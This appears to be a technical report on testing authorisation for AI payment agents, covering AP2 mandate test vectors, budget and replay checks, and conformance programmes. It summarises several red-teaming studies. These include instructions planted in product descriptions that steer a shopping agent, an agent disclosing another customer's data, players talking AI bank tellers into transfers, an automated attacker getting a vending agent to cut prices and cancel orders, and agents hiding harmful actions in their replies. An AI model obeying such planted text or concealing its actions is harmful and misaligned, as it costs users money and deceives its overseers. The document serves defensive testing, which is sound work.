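The grocery mandate allows up to $300 in total and $150 per purchase at either of two shops, A and B. A test set can start from one valid purchase of $120 at shop A and change one detail in each further case.

| Case | Change to the valid purchase | Check that should refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | None, so the verifier should accept |
| Altered amount | Someone changes $120 to $140 after the agent has signed | Fingerprint of the mandate's contents |
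| Wrong agent key | Another agent signs the closed mandate with its own key | Match with the key in `cnf` |
| Unlisted shop | The right agent signs for $120 at shop C | List of allowed payees |
| Expired mandate | The clock reads one day after the open mandate's expiry | Expiry time |
| Replay at another merchant | Shop B receives the closed checkout mandate that shop A accepted | Match with shop B's own checkout |
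| Truncated chain | The agent presents its closed mandate without the open one | Whether a user or trusted provider signed |

The altered amount stays below the $150 ceiling because a verifier with no protection against tampering would still refuse a $160 purchase, and the test would miss the fault. The replay goes to shop B for the same reason, since B is on the user's list and checking the list alone won't stop it.

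A verifier could check every signature and still accept an altered amount. In AP2's mandate format, the signature covers fingerprints of the contents, and the readable contents are sent with it. Changing $120 to $140 in the readable contents leaves the signature valid, so to detect the change the verifier has to recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the signed one.

The replay case can mislead testers in a similar way. A closed mandate has an audience field for its intended recipient, but in AP2's sample checkout mandate the audience is just the word `merchant`. If both shops expect that word, checking the audience can't tell them apart, and shop B has to compare the hash in the mandate with its own latest checkout. FARIGATE enforces the audience and one-time number only when the customer's system supplies the expected values, and otherwise records those checks as skipped. A vector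 that supplies the values will pass even if the customer's live system never does, so the tester should run the case with the live system's own settings.

The truncated chain contains only a closed mandate, so it looks like an ordinary purchase with the user present, in which the user signs a closed mandate and no open one. A verifier that doesn't check who signed the closed mandate would let the agent spend without limits. A tester should also try submitting only the open mandate, which someone might have stolen. The verifier should refuse it because nobody has signed for a specific purchase.

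The expiry case uses a full day because AP2 doesn't specify how much clock error a verifier should allow. FARIGATE allows 300 seconds, so a mandate that expired two minutes ago would pass there and fail at a stricter verifier, and a tester couldn't call either result wrong under the specification.

### Refusals for the wrong reason

A verifier that refuses everything would catch all six faulty mandates, so the set needs the control. Even with a control, a refusal can be accidental. AbsoluteJS's developers, who publish a suite of attacks on agents, found this in their own tests. Some tests checked whether an agent could reach forbidden network addresses, and counted any failed connection as a successful defence. One address could not work on any machine, so before version 0.15.0 the suite reported a pass even for products with no defence. The developers concluded that "an unnamed rejection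 is indistinguishable from an accident", and now require each test to name the defence that caused the refusal.

AP2 makes this harder because two of its error codes arguably fit a purchase at shop C. `invalid_mandate` means that the mandate does not approve the requested action, and `unresolved_constraint` means that the verifier cannot show that the action is within the mandate's limits. The choice affects the user, because `invalid_mandate` ends the attempt, while `unresolved_constraint` still allows the user to approve the purchase in person. Until AP2 specifies which code applies, a tester can accept either and use the product's logs to find which check failed.

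### Three purchases that add up to $320

Each case in the table tests one purchase, but testing a budget takes several. If the agent tries to spend $120, then $110, then $90, each amount is under the $150 ceiling, so a verifier that ignores the budget will accept all three, for a total of $320. The tester should set the mandate's recurrence to `ON_DEMAND`, because with `MONTHLY` the verifier would refuse the second purchase for coming too soon and the budget would go untested.

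When the purchases arrive in sequence, the verifier's total goes from $0 to $120 and then to $230. The $90 purchase must fail because

230 + 90 = 320 > 300.

The tester then tries $70, which would bring the total to exactly $300. A verifier that accepts this purchase has neither added the refused $90 to its total nor locked the mandate. AP2's wording leaves some doubt about whether the refused $90 should count. Under AP2, the total includes the amounts of "previously closed" mandates, and the refused $90 was in a closed mandate, but the verifier adds an amount after approval. Presumably only approved purchases count.

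A verifier can pass when purchases arrive one at a time and still fail when they overlap. After the $120 purchase, the tester sends the $110 and $90 purchases at the same moment. If the verifier starts from $120 for both, it calculates totals of $230 and $210 and accepts both, although the combined total is $320. The registry of one-time numbers that Lan and colleagues proposed against replay would not help, because the two purchases use separate mandates with different numbers. The verifier has to check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step.

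Some products let a client look up the remaining budget first, but this doesn't solve the problem. According to Dakota's developer documentation page *get a mandates remaining budget beta*, the figure is advisory, and looking it up doesn't reserve any of the budget. Two purchases can therefore both be checked against the same remaining $180.

An ordinary test vector can't express the right answer to the parallel test, because either purchase may arrive first. The suite has to check instead that the accepted purchases never total more than $300. It shouldn't require exactly one of the two to succeed, because AP2 allows credential providers, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates. One overspend proves the fault, but the tester has to repeat the attempt many times because the requests may not overlap closely enough to expose it, even in a hundred runs.

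The purchases can also go through two verifiers that keep separate records. If the first has accepted $120 and the second $110, either will accept the $90 purchase, because it would bring the first verifier's total to only $210 or the second's to $200. Both verifiers calculate correctly, but the user loses $320 in total, which is $20 more than the limit.

A proposed addition to AP2's sample code, *Cross-Merchant Budget Enforcement*, shows two merchants each accepting $60 under a $100 mandate. AP2's budget function relies on its caller for the amount the agent has already spent, and each merchant reports zero. The proposal adds an outside authority with a single ledger. Before accepting a payment, a merchant has the authority check and hold the amount, then confirms the hold if the payment succeeds or releases it if the payment fails. The demonstration runs inside one program, so it doesn't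 show what happens when the authority is slow or unreachable.

A single credential provider can do the same job only if it handles every payment, but AP2 lets a mandate list several payment instruments, which may come from different wallets. Good Meta offers a hosted service that tracks one budget across several services, and argues that separately run verifiers can't do this. The argument is sound, though Good Meta benefits from it.

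A suite that connects to one product through one adapter can't run the test with two verifiers. The target of evaluation has to be the whole arrangement, including whatever the verifiers share. Even tests of a single product have to check that it enforces budgets. FARIGATE, according to its documentation, records budget and recurrence limits but does not yet enforce them, so it could pass all six single-purchase cases and still accept the $320.

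### Errors in the answer key

Good Meta presents the use of AP2's SDK as a strength, since a pass then means that a product matches AP2's working code rather than one company's interpretation of the text. But the tests then also treat any error in that reference implementation as correct. Two of the findings described so far concern this code. Its budget function accepts the caller's total without checking it, and it includes an unsigned risk score that no verifier checks. A product that copied both would still match the reference implementation.

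A test suite can fail a product for being stricter than the software that supplied the expected results. FARIGATE refuses any mandate that arrives with contents matching none of the signed fingerprints. According to its documentation, AP2's SDK silently drops such contents and continues. If a test vector included harmless unmatched contents and took its expected result from the SDK, FARIGATE would fail the test.

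Such errors can become permanent under the contribution rules of the Agent Identity Protocol, which require anyone who adds a vector to confirm that the reference implementation passes it. A vector that exposed a fault in the reference implementation would fail this check until someone repaired the code. The rules also ask contributors to explain why the expected result is correct, which is a better safeguard if reviewers take it seriously.

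It is more reliable to write the expected answer from the specification before running any code, and to investigate when the reference implementation disagrees. Testers can also feed the same unusual inputs to several independent verifiers and look for differences. *CryptoScope* (2025), a study of tools for finding faults in cryptographic software, describes Cryptofuzz, a program that tests cryptographic libraries this way. Comparing verifiers doesn't require expected answers, but someone has to examine each difference, and the comparison misses any mistake that all the verifiers share.

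### When the specification gives no clear answer

Sometimes even a careful reader can't determine a test case's correct answer from the specification. Each AP2 mandate has a field called `vct` that identifies its type. For a closed payment mandate, the text of v0.2 requires the value `mandate.payment.1`, but the table of fields on the same page requires `mandate.payment`. Checkout mandates have the same problem, and the contradiction was still there in late August 2026. Because AP2 requires implementations to match the value exactly, a verifier that follows the table will refuse every mandate that follows the text. The designers very probably meant the ending `.1`, which all the examples and FARIGATE use. A tester can reasonably adopt it but should record it as a ruling.

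Other gaps affect how much an agent can spend. A purchase passes a recurrence limit of 12 if 12 is greater than or equal to "the current occurrences", but AP2 doesn't specify whether that count includes the purchase being checked. If it doesn't, the agent can make a thirteenth purchase.

The unit of payment amounts also changed between versions. Countersign, which makes software that checks payments against a company's policies, handles amounts in dollars for the older AP2 format and in cents for version 0.2. A verifier that treated dollars as cents could read a $120 payment as $1.20 and approve it under almost any limit. A good test suite would include an amount in the old format, which version 0.2 verifiers should refuse.

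Project Wycheproof, a widely used test suite for cryptographic software, has a label for unclear cases. Its test vectors are marked valid, invalid or acceptable, according to skills.sh's *wycheproof*, a guide for developers. A library may accept or refuse an "acceptable" case without failing. An AP2 suite could use such a label for a mandate that expired two minutes ago, and publish the list of these cases so that the standard's authors can settle them. The suite shouldn't use the label for every awkward case, though. The thirteenth purchase costs the user money, so it needs to be marked either valid or invalid.

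### A rule that the agent must enforce on itself

One case causes trouble for testers even though AP2 is clear about it. Suppose a user signs a mandate for one pair of shoes at up to $100, with no recurrence and no budget. An agent under an attacker's influence then signs two closed mandates, each for a different $100 pair. Both are within the limit, and neither is a replay, because each is new and the agent uses it only once.

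AP2 forbids this, but it puts the duty on the shopping agent, which must not release a second authorisation until it receives a signed rejection of the first. Credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject the overlap, so a verifier that accepts both purchases still conforms to the specification. The rule therefore relies on the shopping agent, which AP2's designers don't trust. The security notes assign the duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the language model. This may be a mistake, because the implementation notes suggest guarding the agent's key with deterministic code.

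A conformance test of the verifier can't fail a product for accepting the second pair of shoes. If the target of evaluation includes the code that guards the agent's key, the tester can instead ask that code to sign a second mandate while the first is still pending. Otherwise, the programme can add a stricter rule for verifiers and report it separately, as Good Meta does with its five extra checks. The stricter rule is better for users because it holds even when the attacker controls the whole agent, but it requires changing "may" to "must", either in the standard or in the programme's own rules.

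### Suites that only check agreement

Many test suites in this field check whether two implementations produce the same bytes from the same data. The Agent Passport System, software that gives agents identities and passes limited authority between them, has such a suite. Saleme points out in *Every agent passport layer is grading its own exam* that the suite shows that two systems agree, but not that either is right. The system's developers appear to accept this. They write in their documentation that the suite does not replace tests of running software, and they list receipts with valid signatures that a verifier must still reject, for example because the delegation has expired or been revoked. The criticism is correct, although Saleme builds a rival set of 474 attack tests and so has an interest in making it.

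Agreement is still worth testing, because if a merchant's software and a wallet's software write the same basket differently, even by a single space, the hashes won't match and the software will refuse valid purchases. Ratify's *Conformance suite* has 59 fixed cases for software that handles delegated authority, and its developers promise that any two products that pass will be interoperable byte for byte. Eleven of the cases are invalid inputs that a product must reject.

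PQSafe, which makes signing software for AP2-style mandates, tests six cases in six programming languages. Five are valid mandates and one has an altered amount. The altered mandate exposed a defect in how a published cryptographic library verified signatures, which led the developers to start comparing implementations. This is only one example, but it suggests that adding another forged mandate to a test suite is more useful than adding another valid one.

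MPCP is another protocol for controlling agents' payments. Its *Conformance* sets out cumulative levels, which are a sensible way to keep the two kinds of result separate. The lowest level only requires a product to produce the right hashes. The second adds the structure of the records, and the third requires the product to verify signatures, links, budgets and expiry times. A buyer can then see that meeting only the lowest level is no evidence that a product refuses an overspend.

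### The record of Project Wycheproof

The best evidence that fixed vectors find real faults comes from cryptography. Google launched Project Wycheproof in 2016 to collect known attacks on cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data and check signatures. Developers could then test their libraries without reading hundreds of academic papers. According to *CryptoScope*, the project has over 80 test cases and has helped uncover more than 40 implementation bugs. Specialists wrote many of these libraries, so a similar effort would probably find faults in new AP2 verifiers too.

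A community of maintainers has since taken over the project from Google. The current project description, C2SP's *wycheproof*, says that the test vectors cover known attacks, inconsistencies in specifications and other bugs, and use a documented format that any programming language can read. Developers still need an adapter for each language, which *CryptoScope* considers a limit on the suite's reach.

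Test vectors remain useful after the first faults are fixed. *Point Intervention* (2024), a study of how to generate better vectors, describes their use in NSS, the cryptographic library used by Firefox. An older set of NSS tests has only 21 vectors for a common signature method, seven for each of three variants. The developers therefore also run Wycheproof's vectors every time the code changes, which catches old faults that return.

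AP2's sample mandates use one of those three variants, ECDSA on the P-256 curve, so a tester can use Wycheproof on the signature code inside an AP2 verifier. Wycheproof won't test limits, budgets or the links between mandates, which need their own test vectors.

When it launched Project Wycheproof, Google (2016) said that a library that passes the tests is "not vulnerable to the attacks that Project Wycheproof tries to detect", but may still be insecure. Nobody knows how many bugs the test vectors missed beyond the 40 they found. The correct results were also easier to determine for Wycheproof than they are for AP2 mandates, because mathematics determines whether most signatures are valid, while the right answer for a mandate often depends on a sentence in a draft.

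### How the OpenID Foundation certifies bank interfaces

The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, is the closest precedent for a test suite with an official programme. Its Financial-grade API (FAPI) rules protect the interfaces through which banks let other companies read accounts or start payments with a customer's permission. Like AP2, FAPI deals with software that acts on a user's authority.

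The Foundation's suite includes attacks as well as valid requests. Under OpenID Foundation's *Conformance Testing for FAPI 2 and FAPI1 Advanced-Final OPs*, companies register two clients with different keys before they start. The suite uses both clients for attacks such as having one use a valid access token that belongs to the other, which resembles the wrong-key case for the grocery mandate. The suite also has variants for national schemes. The British variant adds tests to the ordinary ones because banks there require a company to register what it intends to do before the customer approves it. An AP2 programme could likewise keep a common core and add tests for particular networks or countries.

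The Foundation writes the tests, and the company that built the server runs them. The company then submits its logs and a signed declaration that the server conforms. The Foundation publishes both and adds the product to a public list. This process, called self-certification, is cheap and quick enough for many companies to take part. Publication somewhat discourages false declarations, because customers and rivals can read them and see exactly which tests ran.

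The company still chooses which build to test and how to configure it, and no outsider watches the tests. If the server fails, the company can repair it and run the suite again before submitting anything, so the public list doesn't show how many attempts a product needed.

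## Experiments that attack the agent and its authorisation gateway

Stored test cases work less well for a shopping agent's language model, because the model may answer the same request differently each time and an attacker can word a request in countless ways. Researchers therefore attack an agent many times and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a predefined goal. In payment experiments, that goal can be any of three events, and published claims often combine them.

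Suppose text on a web page persuades the grocery agent to send $90 to shop C, which is not on the user's list. The attacker has fooled the model as soon as the agent requests the payment. An authorisation gateway or a verifier may still refuse the request because of the payee. If both let it through, a bank's fraud controls may stop the payment before any money moves. The chance of a loss from one attempt is therefore

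P(loss) = P(fooled) × P(allowed | fooled) × P(completed | fooled and allowed),

where the bar means "given". If an attack fools the model 2% of the time, the checks allow 5% of the resulting requests and 90% of those payments complete, the chance of a loss is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or 0.09%.

The middle factor depends on the attacker's goal. It should be zero for a payment to shop C, but it is one for the $120 gift card at a listed shop, because that purchase passes every check. Reporting a single success rate for "the agent" hides this difference.

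### Product descriptions that steer an AP2 agent

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) attacked a shopping system they had built on the first version of AP2. Its four agents, all running on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, played the shopper's assistant, the merchant, the credential provider and the payment processor. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes and had to approve the purchase in person.

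In one attack, a merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first. The agent ranked products sensibly in all ten trials without the instruction, but put the merchant's product first in all ten trials with it. Six of those rankings clearly contradicted the user's wishes, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the instruction's effect is harder to isolate.

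In the other attack, a dishonest user asked the agent for other customers' stored details. The agent disclosed another account's data in two of ten trials and partly complied in three more.

Signatures did not help against the ranking attack because the agent ranks products before anyone signs a mandate, so a valid signature does not show why those shoes were at the top of the list. The data leak did not involve a forged mandate either. In one typical failure, the system accepted an identity that the user had typed in and fetched the data without verifying that identity again. It did not check that the logged-in user matched the requested account. A tester can test for this check with a fixed case that uses two test customers. Ordinary code should refuse a mismatched request every time, whatever the model outputs.

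With ten trials per condition, the success rates are imprecise. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and two out of ten with anything from about 3% to 56%. Debi and colleagues also tested only one shopping task and one model, which is now old. Success in the ranking attack meant first place on a list, and the user still had to review the basket. The experiment shows that a merchant could fool this model, but it did not measure how often a user would have paid for the wrong shoes.

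When the user is away, nobody reviews the ranking, so an attack can make the user overpay. In *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, shopping agents chose close to the cheapest suitable item when not under attack. When persuasive text was planted in search results and product pages, they chose items two to three times as expensive for the same task. In one example, the agent saw a price of $13.71 but spent $49.99. A mandate with a $50 ceiling would have allowed that purchase.

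How much the user leaves open probably affects how easily an attacker can steer the agent. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, sorts shopping tasks by how much they leave open. Reordering last month's T-shirt is fully specified, while "Please buy a smart watch for me" leaves the details open. Another task asks the agent to read an urgent email from Alice and do what she requests, which leaves the action itself open. Because the user has told the agent to follow instructions in the email, finding an instruction there is no sign of an attack. A tester of payment agents should report a separate attack success rate for each kind of task, since a low rate on repeat orders would be little evidence of how well an agent with a month-long open mandate resists attack.

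### A public contest against a gateway

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a gateway called the Open Agent Passport. The gateway checks each action the agent requests, such as a transfer of funds, against a signed "passport" listing the agent's permitted actions and limits. It refuses the action if it cannot find a valid passport or a matching policy.

Uchibeke's company, APort, tested the gateway in a public contest in March 2026. Players tried to talk AI bank tellers into transferring simulated money. Each level had its own passport, and the top level carried a $5,000 prize. Uchibeke reports the results by level in *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker*.

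| Level | Transfers the policy allowed | Attempts | Attempts won | Gateway decisions that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To anyone, up to $50,000 | 788 | 74.6% | 1% |
| 2 | To three recipients, up to $2,500 | 916 | 15.4% | 66% |
| 3 | To one recipient, up to $500 | 572 | 18.0% | 19% |
| 4 | To the right recipient, with an audit code | 1,371 | 87.2% | 15% |
| 5 | None | 877 | 0% | 100% |

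The paper counts 879 attempts at level 5, two more than this tally. Players succeeded in 74.6% of attempts at level 1, where the policy was permissive, and in none at level 5, where it was restrictive. The gateway was running at both levels, so this comparison does not show how the model performs with and without one. At level 1 the gateway correctly allowed 581 of the 586 transfer requests it received, because the policy permitted almost anything, so the 74.6% essentially measures how often players fooled the model.

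The lack of any successes in 879 attempts at level 5 is weaker evidence than it looks. The level 5 passport had no permitted actions, no approved recipients and a limit of $0. Uchibeke, in *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*, calls the level "unwinnable by design". The attempts therefore tested only whether the gateway would refuse every request when set to do so. That result has some value, because a bug could have let a request through. But the published reasons for refusal suggest that the players exercised very little of the code. At level 5 the gateway refused 1,453 requests for an unknown capability, 308 for a missing one and 150 because they were malformed, which accounts for all 1,911 of its decisions there. Apparently no request reached the rules on amounts and recipients, which a grocery mandate relies on.

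It is also unclear how often players fooled the model at level 5. Uchibeke later reported that they convinced it 879 times, but that is the number of attempts. At level 1, about a quarter of attempts never produced a transfer request. Some attempts at level 5 produced several requests, so the 1,911 decisions do not show how many attempts produced at least one.

Level 4 is more informative because players got transfers past both the model and the gateway, and with real accounts the money would probably have moved. Players called a recipient lookup tool repeatedly until they found the approved recipient, then coaxed the model into revealing the format of the audit code. The gateway, as Uchibeke describes it, checked that a code had the right format. Uchibeke concludes that the defence did not fail, because the transfers satisfied the policy. The gateway did enforce the policy, but a code that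 no auditor issued is not an approval, and the policy did not require codes to be checked against a record of those issued. A tester would catch this by submitting a correctly formatted code that nobody had issued.

Uchibeke's accounts of the contest also conflict. The earlier one gives 127 gateway decisions at level 3 and a 15% refusal rate at level 4, while the later one gives about 1,020 decisions and a refusal rate of about 70%. The overall totals agree, and the paper's figures fit the earlier account. APort has promised to release anonymised data, which should resolve the discrepancy.

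Conditions also changed during the contest. A player complained on the event's page, CTFtime's *APort Vault CTF* (2026), that the organisers had revealed the recipients' addresses only after several days and that some levels could not be solved until then. Uchibeke replied that the organisers had only added hints. Another player quoted an in-game message that level 5 was "intentionally unwinnable", which gave players who read it little reason to try their best on that level.

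The paper discloses that Uchibeke founded the company and lists several limitations. Players volunteered, chose their own levels and mostly tried persuasion, with few attacks on the protocol. They could not see the policy, and the contest covered only banking. Version 1.0 of the gateway judges each call separately, so a series of small transfers can exceed a total limit. It would presumably allow the three grocery purchases that add up to $320. The gateway can stop only the calls that the surrounding software sends to it, so a tester with access to that software should look for a route to the payment tool that bypasses the gateway.

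### What 879 failures can establish

Imagine a better contest, in which the gateway enforces a working grocery mandate and 879 attempts to overspend all fail. Assume that each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and that no attempt affects another. The chance of 879 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^879. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^879 = 0.05

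*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/879) ≈ 0.0034

The true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.34%, or about one attempt in 300. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper bound. Uchibeke prefers 99% confidence, which raises the bound to 0.52%.

A rate of 0.34% sounds small, but attackers can try again. In 1,000 attempts, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.0034)^1000 ≈ 0.97.

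To bring the upper bound below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 attempts without a success, the smallest whole number *n* for which 0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05 (*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2). A bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many attempts. If any attempt succeeds, the tester has found a fault and no longer needs the bound.

These calculations make sense only if the attempts differ from one another. If the gateway is deterministic and its state doesn't change, a tester learns about as much from one request as from 879 copies of it. A few dozen well-chosen test vectors may reveal more about the gateway's code than thousands of chat sessions. The statistics apply better to the model, because its answers vary.

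### Attackers who learn

Real attackers' attempts are not independent, partly because people repeat themselves. The APort contest drew players from 459 internet addresses. If players from every address had reached level 5, and all the attempts from each address had repeated a single idea, the evidence would amount to 459 independent failed attempts and the bound would rise to 0.65%. With only 50 distinct ideas, the bound would be 5.8%.

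Attackers also learn from failure. At level 4, each wrong guess at a recipient narrowed the search and made the later success more likely, yet the formula counts those failures as evidence of safety. Once somebody finds a method that works, they can repeat it or share it, and the success rate rises sharply.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports such jumps in a large public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. In 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 464 participants planted instructions in emails, web pages, code and similar material. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. For several models, they began to grow faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, which a tester who stopped at 879 would have missed. This was perhaps because participants had found an effective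 strategy and reused it.

A few people can account for much of the danger. A single participant wrote a whole family of nearly identical texts telling the agent that it was in a simulation, and this family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The number of skilled attackers and the time they had may therefore matter more than the number of attempts.

Repeated attacks can also succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. According to VentureBeat, a single injection attempt against a screen-using agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 98% chance of at least one success within 20 attempts. The measured rate was 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Presumably some tasks were easy to hijack and others resisted repeated attempts,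 a difference hidden by the 17.8% average. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a result for the model is no substitute for testing a particular agent.

A tester should therefore measure the success rate after different numbers of attempts instead of calculating one rate from another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of an earlier contest with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, did this with a selected set of attacks. One query made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the behaviors tested, and after ten queries the figure was close to 100% for most models.

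The attacks also have to change with the product. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concluded this from its own experiments on agent hijacking, because a system that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. Old attacks remain a useful starting point if they succeeded against a resistant model. In Dziemian and colleagues' transfer tests, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL 235B, a much less resistant model, worked on Opus 4.5.

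### How to read the rates for recent models

In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, whether or not it concealed it. This figure is more relevant to purchases made while the user is away, because the money may be gone before the user reads the reply.

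Participants could try an attack several times and submit only their best version for judging, so the success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Neither figure estimates how often criminals would succeed, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

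The contest was closer to vendor-neutral than APort's. AI companies sponsored it and helped design the scenarios, but several competing companies took part, as did British and American government institutes. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and the results include poor scores for some sponsors' models.

Newer models do better on some of these tests. The figures below for Anthropic's models come from The Decoder, and those for OpenAI's come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

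| Model (mid-2026) | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with planted instructions, average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Same | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Same | 2.94% |

The two companies' figures cannot be compared, because one set comes from tests that allow 15 attempts and the other averages over single attempts in different scenarios. Anthropic also reports no successful attacks on an Opus 5 browser agent in 129 scenarios. Those scenarios are not a random sample of what the agent will meet. If they were, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. None of these tests measures how often a payment would go through.

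Payment tests may become more common. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's contest now recurs and covers unintended financial transactions, and there is a public bounty for attacks on agents in production.

### An automated attack on a vending machine

The most realistic of these experiments targeted a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI gave the attacking model a description of the vending system and a simulated copy to practise on, where it could watch which tools the agent used. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

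Here the attacker fooled the model, and the surrounding software carried out its decisions. The software lacked ordinary checks to stop a customer's message from changing a price and to let only the customer who placed an order, or the operator, cancel it. A tester can test both checks from a second customer's account. The system's minimum price of $0.50 did hold. It did little for the owner of a $100 item, but it shows that a fixed limit can hold even when the model is fooled. OpenAI does not report whether anyone bought the goods at the false price, which determines whether anyone lost money.

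GPT‑Red's results also suggest that contests between human attackers understate the risk. It found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's set, against 13% for the human participants. OpenAI sensibly keeps the model internal so that criminals can't use it, but this means that one of the strongest known attackers belongs to a company whose own products need testing. An outside tester has to build a substitute or negotiate access.

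OpenAI used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The Sol version now fails on about 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct attacks, in which the instruction comes from the user. This is an improvement against GPT‑Red, but a fair test of the model would use an attacker that had no part in its training.

### Losses without a fooled model

A user can also lose money when nobody has fooled the agent. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) presents a benchmark of 20 kinds of fraud and policy breach, built from statistics on 1,068 real payments, most of them far below a dollar. In six of the 20, the seller is who it claims to be but takes more than it should, for example by charging more than its listed price.

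The detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions and did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of attack. They caught only 3% of overcharging because honest prices also vary. In 14.6% of legitimate purchases, the buyer paid more than 1.15 times the quoted price. Overcharges of 15% to 70% partly overlap with this normal variation, and a stricter threshold would block many honest sales.

Signed limits would help with some of these frauds. The detectors caught only 6% of cases in which someone changed the payee, which a list of allowed payees would usually stop. The list would not stop a listed grocery shop from quoting $100 and charging $120. The merchant itself signs the $120 checkout, the hashes match and the amount is under the $150 ceiling. The agent has to compare the final price with the quote it accepted to catch this. A tester can set up a mock shop that raises its price at checkout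 and see whether the agent stops.

Having a person check each payment was impractical for the services in the benchmark, because one review cost about a dollar, 143 times the median payment of $0.007. That cost is much easier to justify for a $120 grocery order.

The figures for individual frauds are rough, with about 30 sessions each and a margin of error of 19 percentage points. One agent made 81.6% of the real payments. Srivastava and Paul also wrote both the attacks and the detectors, although they took more care than most to keep this from inflating the results. They set the thresholds using only honest traffic and confirmed that the benchmark correctly ranked detectors whose relative strength they already knew.

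### A test kit from outside the gateway companies

Saleme's *Agent Security Harness* is an open-source collection of attacks. Version 4.4.0 has 470 tests in 32 modules, and an earlier version had 332 tests. In version 4.4.0, 85 tests concern payments over x402 and L402, a similar protocol that uses the Lightning payment network. Others attack MCP and A2A.

In *Agent Systems Are Failing at Trust Boundaries*, Saleme describes payment tests that check whether a service accepts the same receipt twice, lets an agent with permission for small transactions approve a larger one, or sends funds to the wrong place after an attacker alters the payment details. Each test gives a pass or a fail and records the evidence, so most of the collection works like a conformance suite of hostile inputs and does not adapt to the product as a human attacker would.

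The payment tests consist of sending crafted payment requests and studying the replies, without real transactions. They are therefore safe to run on a test system, but they can show only that a service accepted something it should have refused. To learn whether money would have moved, a tester needs test accounts and access to the ledger. Wang and colleagues had both when they checked x402 payments against the blockchain.

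The harness also prints an overall pass rate, such as 8 out of 10. A buyer should ignore it and read the failures, because a service that passes 84 payment tests but accepts the same receipt twice would score about 99% and still be unsafe. The harness also has a demonstration mode that runs without a target, so a buyer should check that the results come from a real product.

Saleme argues that authorisation gateways need a "neutral adversary", an outside test kit for trying to bypass any company's gateway, replay its approvals and stretch delegated authority beyond its limits. Saleme says APort's contest does not meet this need because the specification's author ran it. The argument is sound. However, Saleme's own harness tests the protocols beneath the gateways, and Saleme concedes that an adversarial test of the authority layer itself is "unbuilt — by me or anyone".

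## Laboratory certification of cards, terminals and authenticators

Payment hardware has had something close to Saleme's neutral adversary for more than twenty years. An outside laboratory usually tries to break a new kind of payment chip before it reaches customers. Laboratories also test PIN terminals and the devices people use to log in without a password.

The schemes all divide the work in much the same way. One body owns the requirements and recognises the laboratories that may test against them. A vendor chooses one of these laboratories and pays it to test a product. The laboratory sends a report to the body, which uses it to approve or reject the product.

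EMVCo owns the requirements for chip cards and the terminals that read them, and is itself owned jointly by American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. It defines the tests but does not run any (EMVCo, 2025). According to EMVCo's *Acceptance Device*, a laboratory that wants to join the scheme applies, signs a contract and chooses an EMVCo-qualified auditor to inspect it. If the auditor's report is good enough, EMVCo adds the laboratory to a public list. EMVCo also qualifies the test tools, so a terminal should get the same result at any laboratory.

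According to EMVCo's guide to terminal testing (EMVCo, 2025), the card networks decide whether to require the use of EMVCo's specifications and set the rules on who bears fraud losses. The certificates matter commercially because of these network rules. Without the rules, a maker could skip the tests and sell a cheaper terminal.

### How EMVCo approves cards and terminals

EMVCo separates functional testing from security evaluation. Level 1 functional tests cover the physical exchange of data, including the electrical contacts and the radio signal. Level 2 functional tests cover the software that carries out the transaction, which on a terminal is called the kernel. According to EMVCo, a contactless terminal needs an approved reader, an approved "entry point" and at least one approved kernel.

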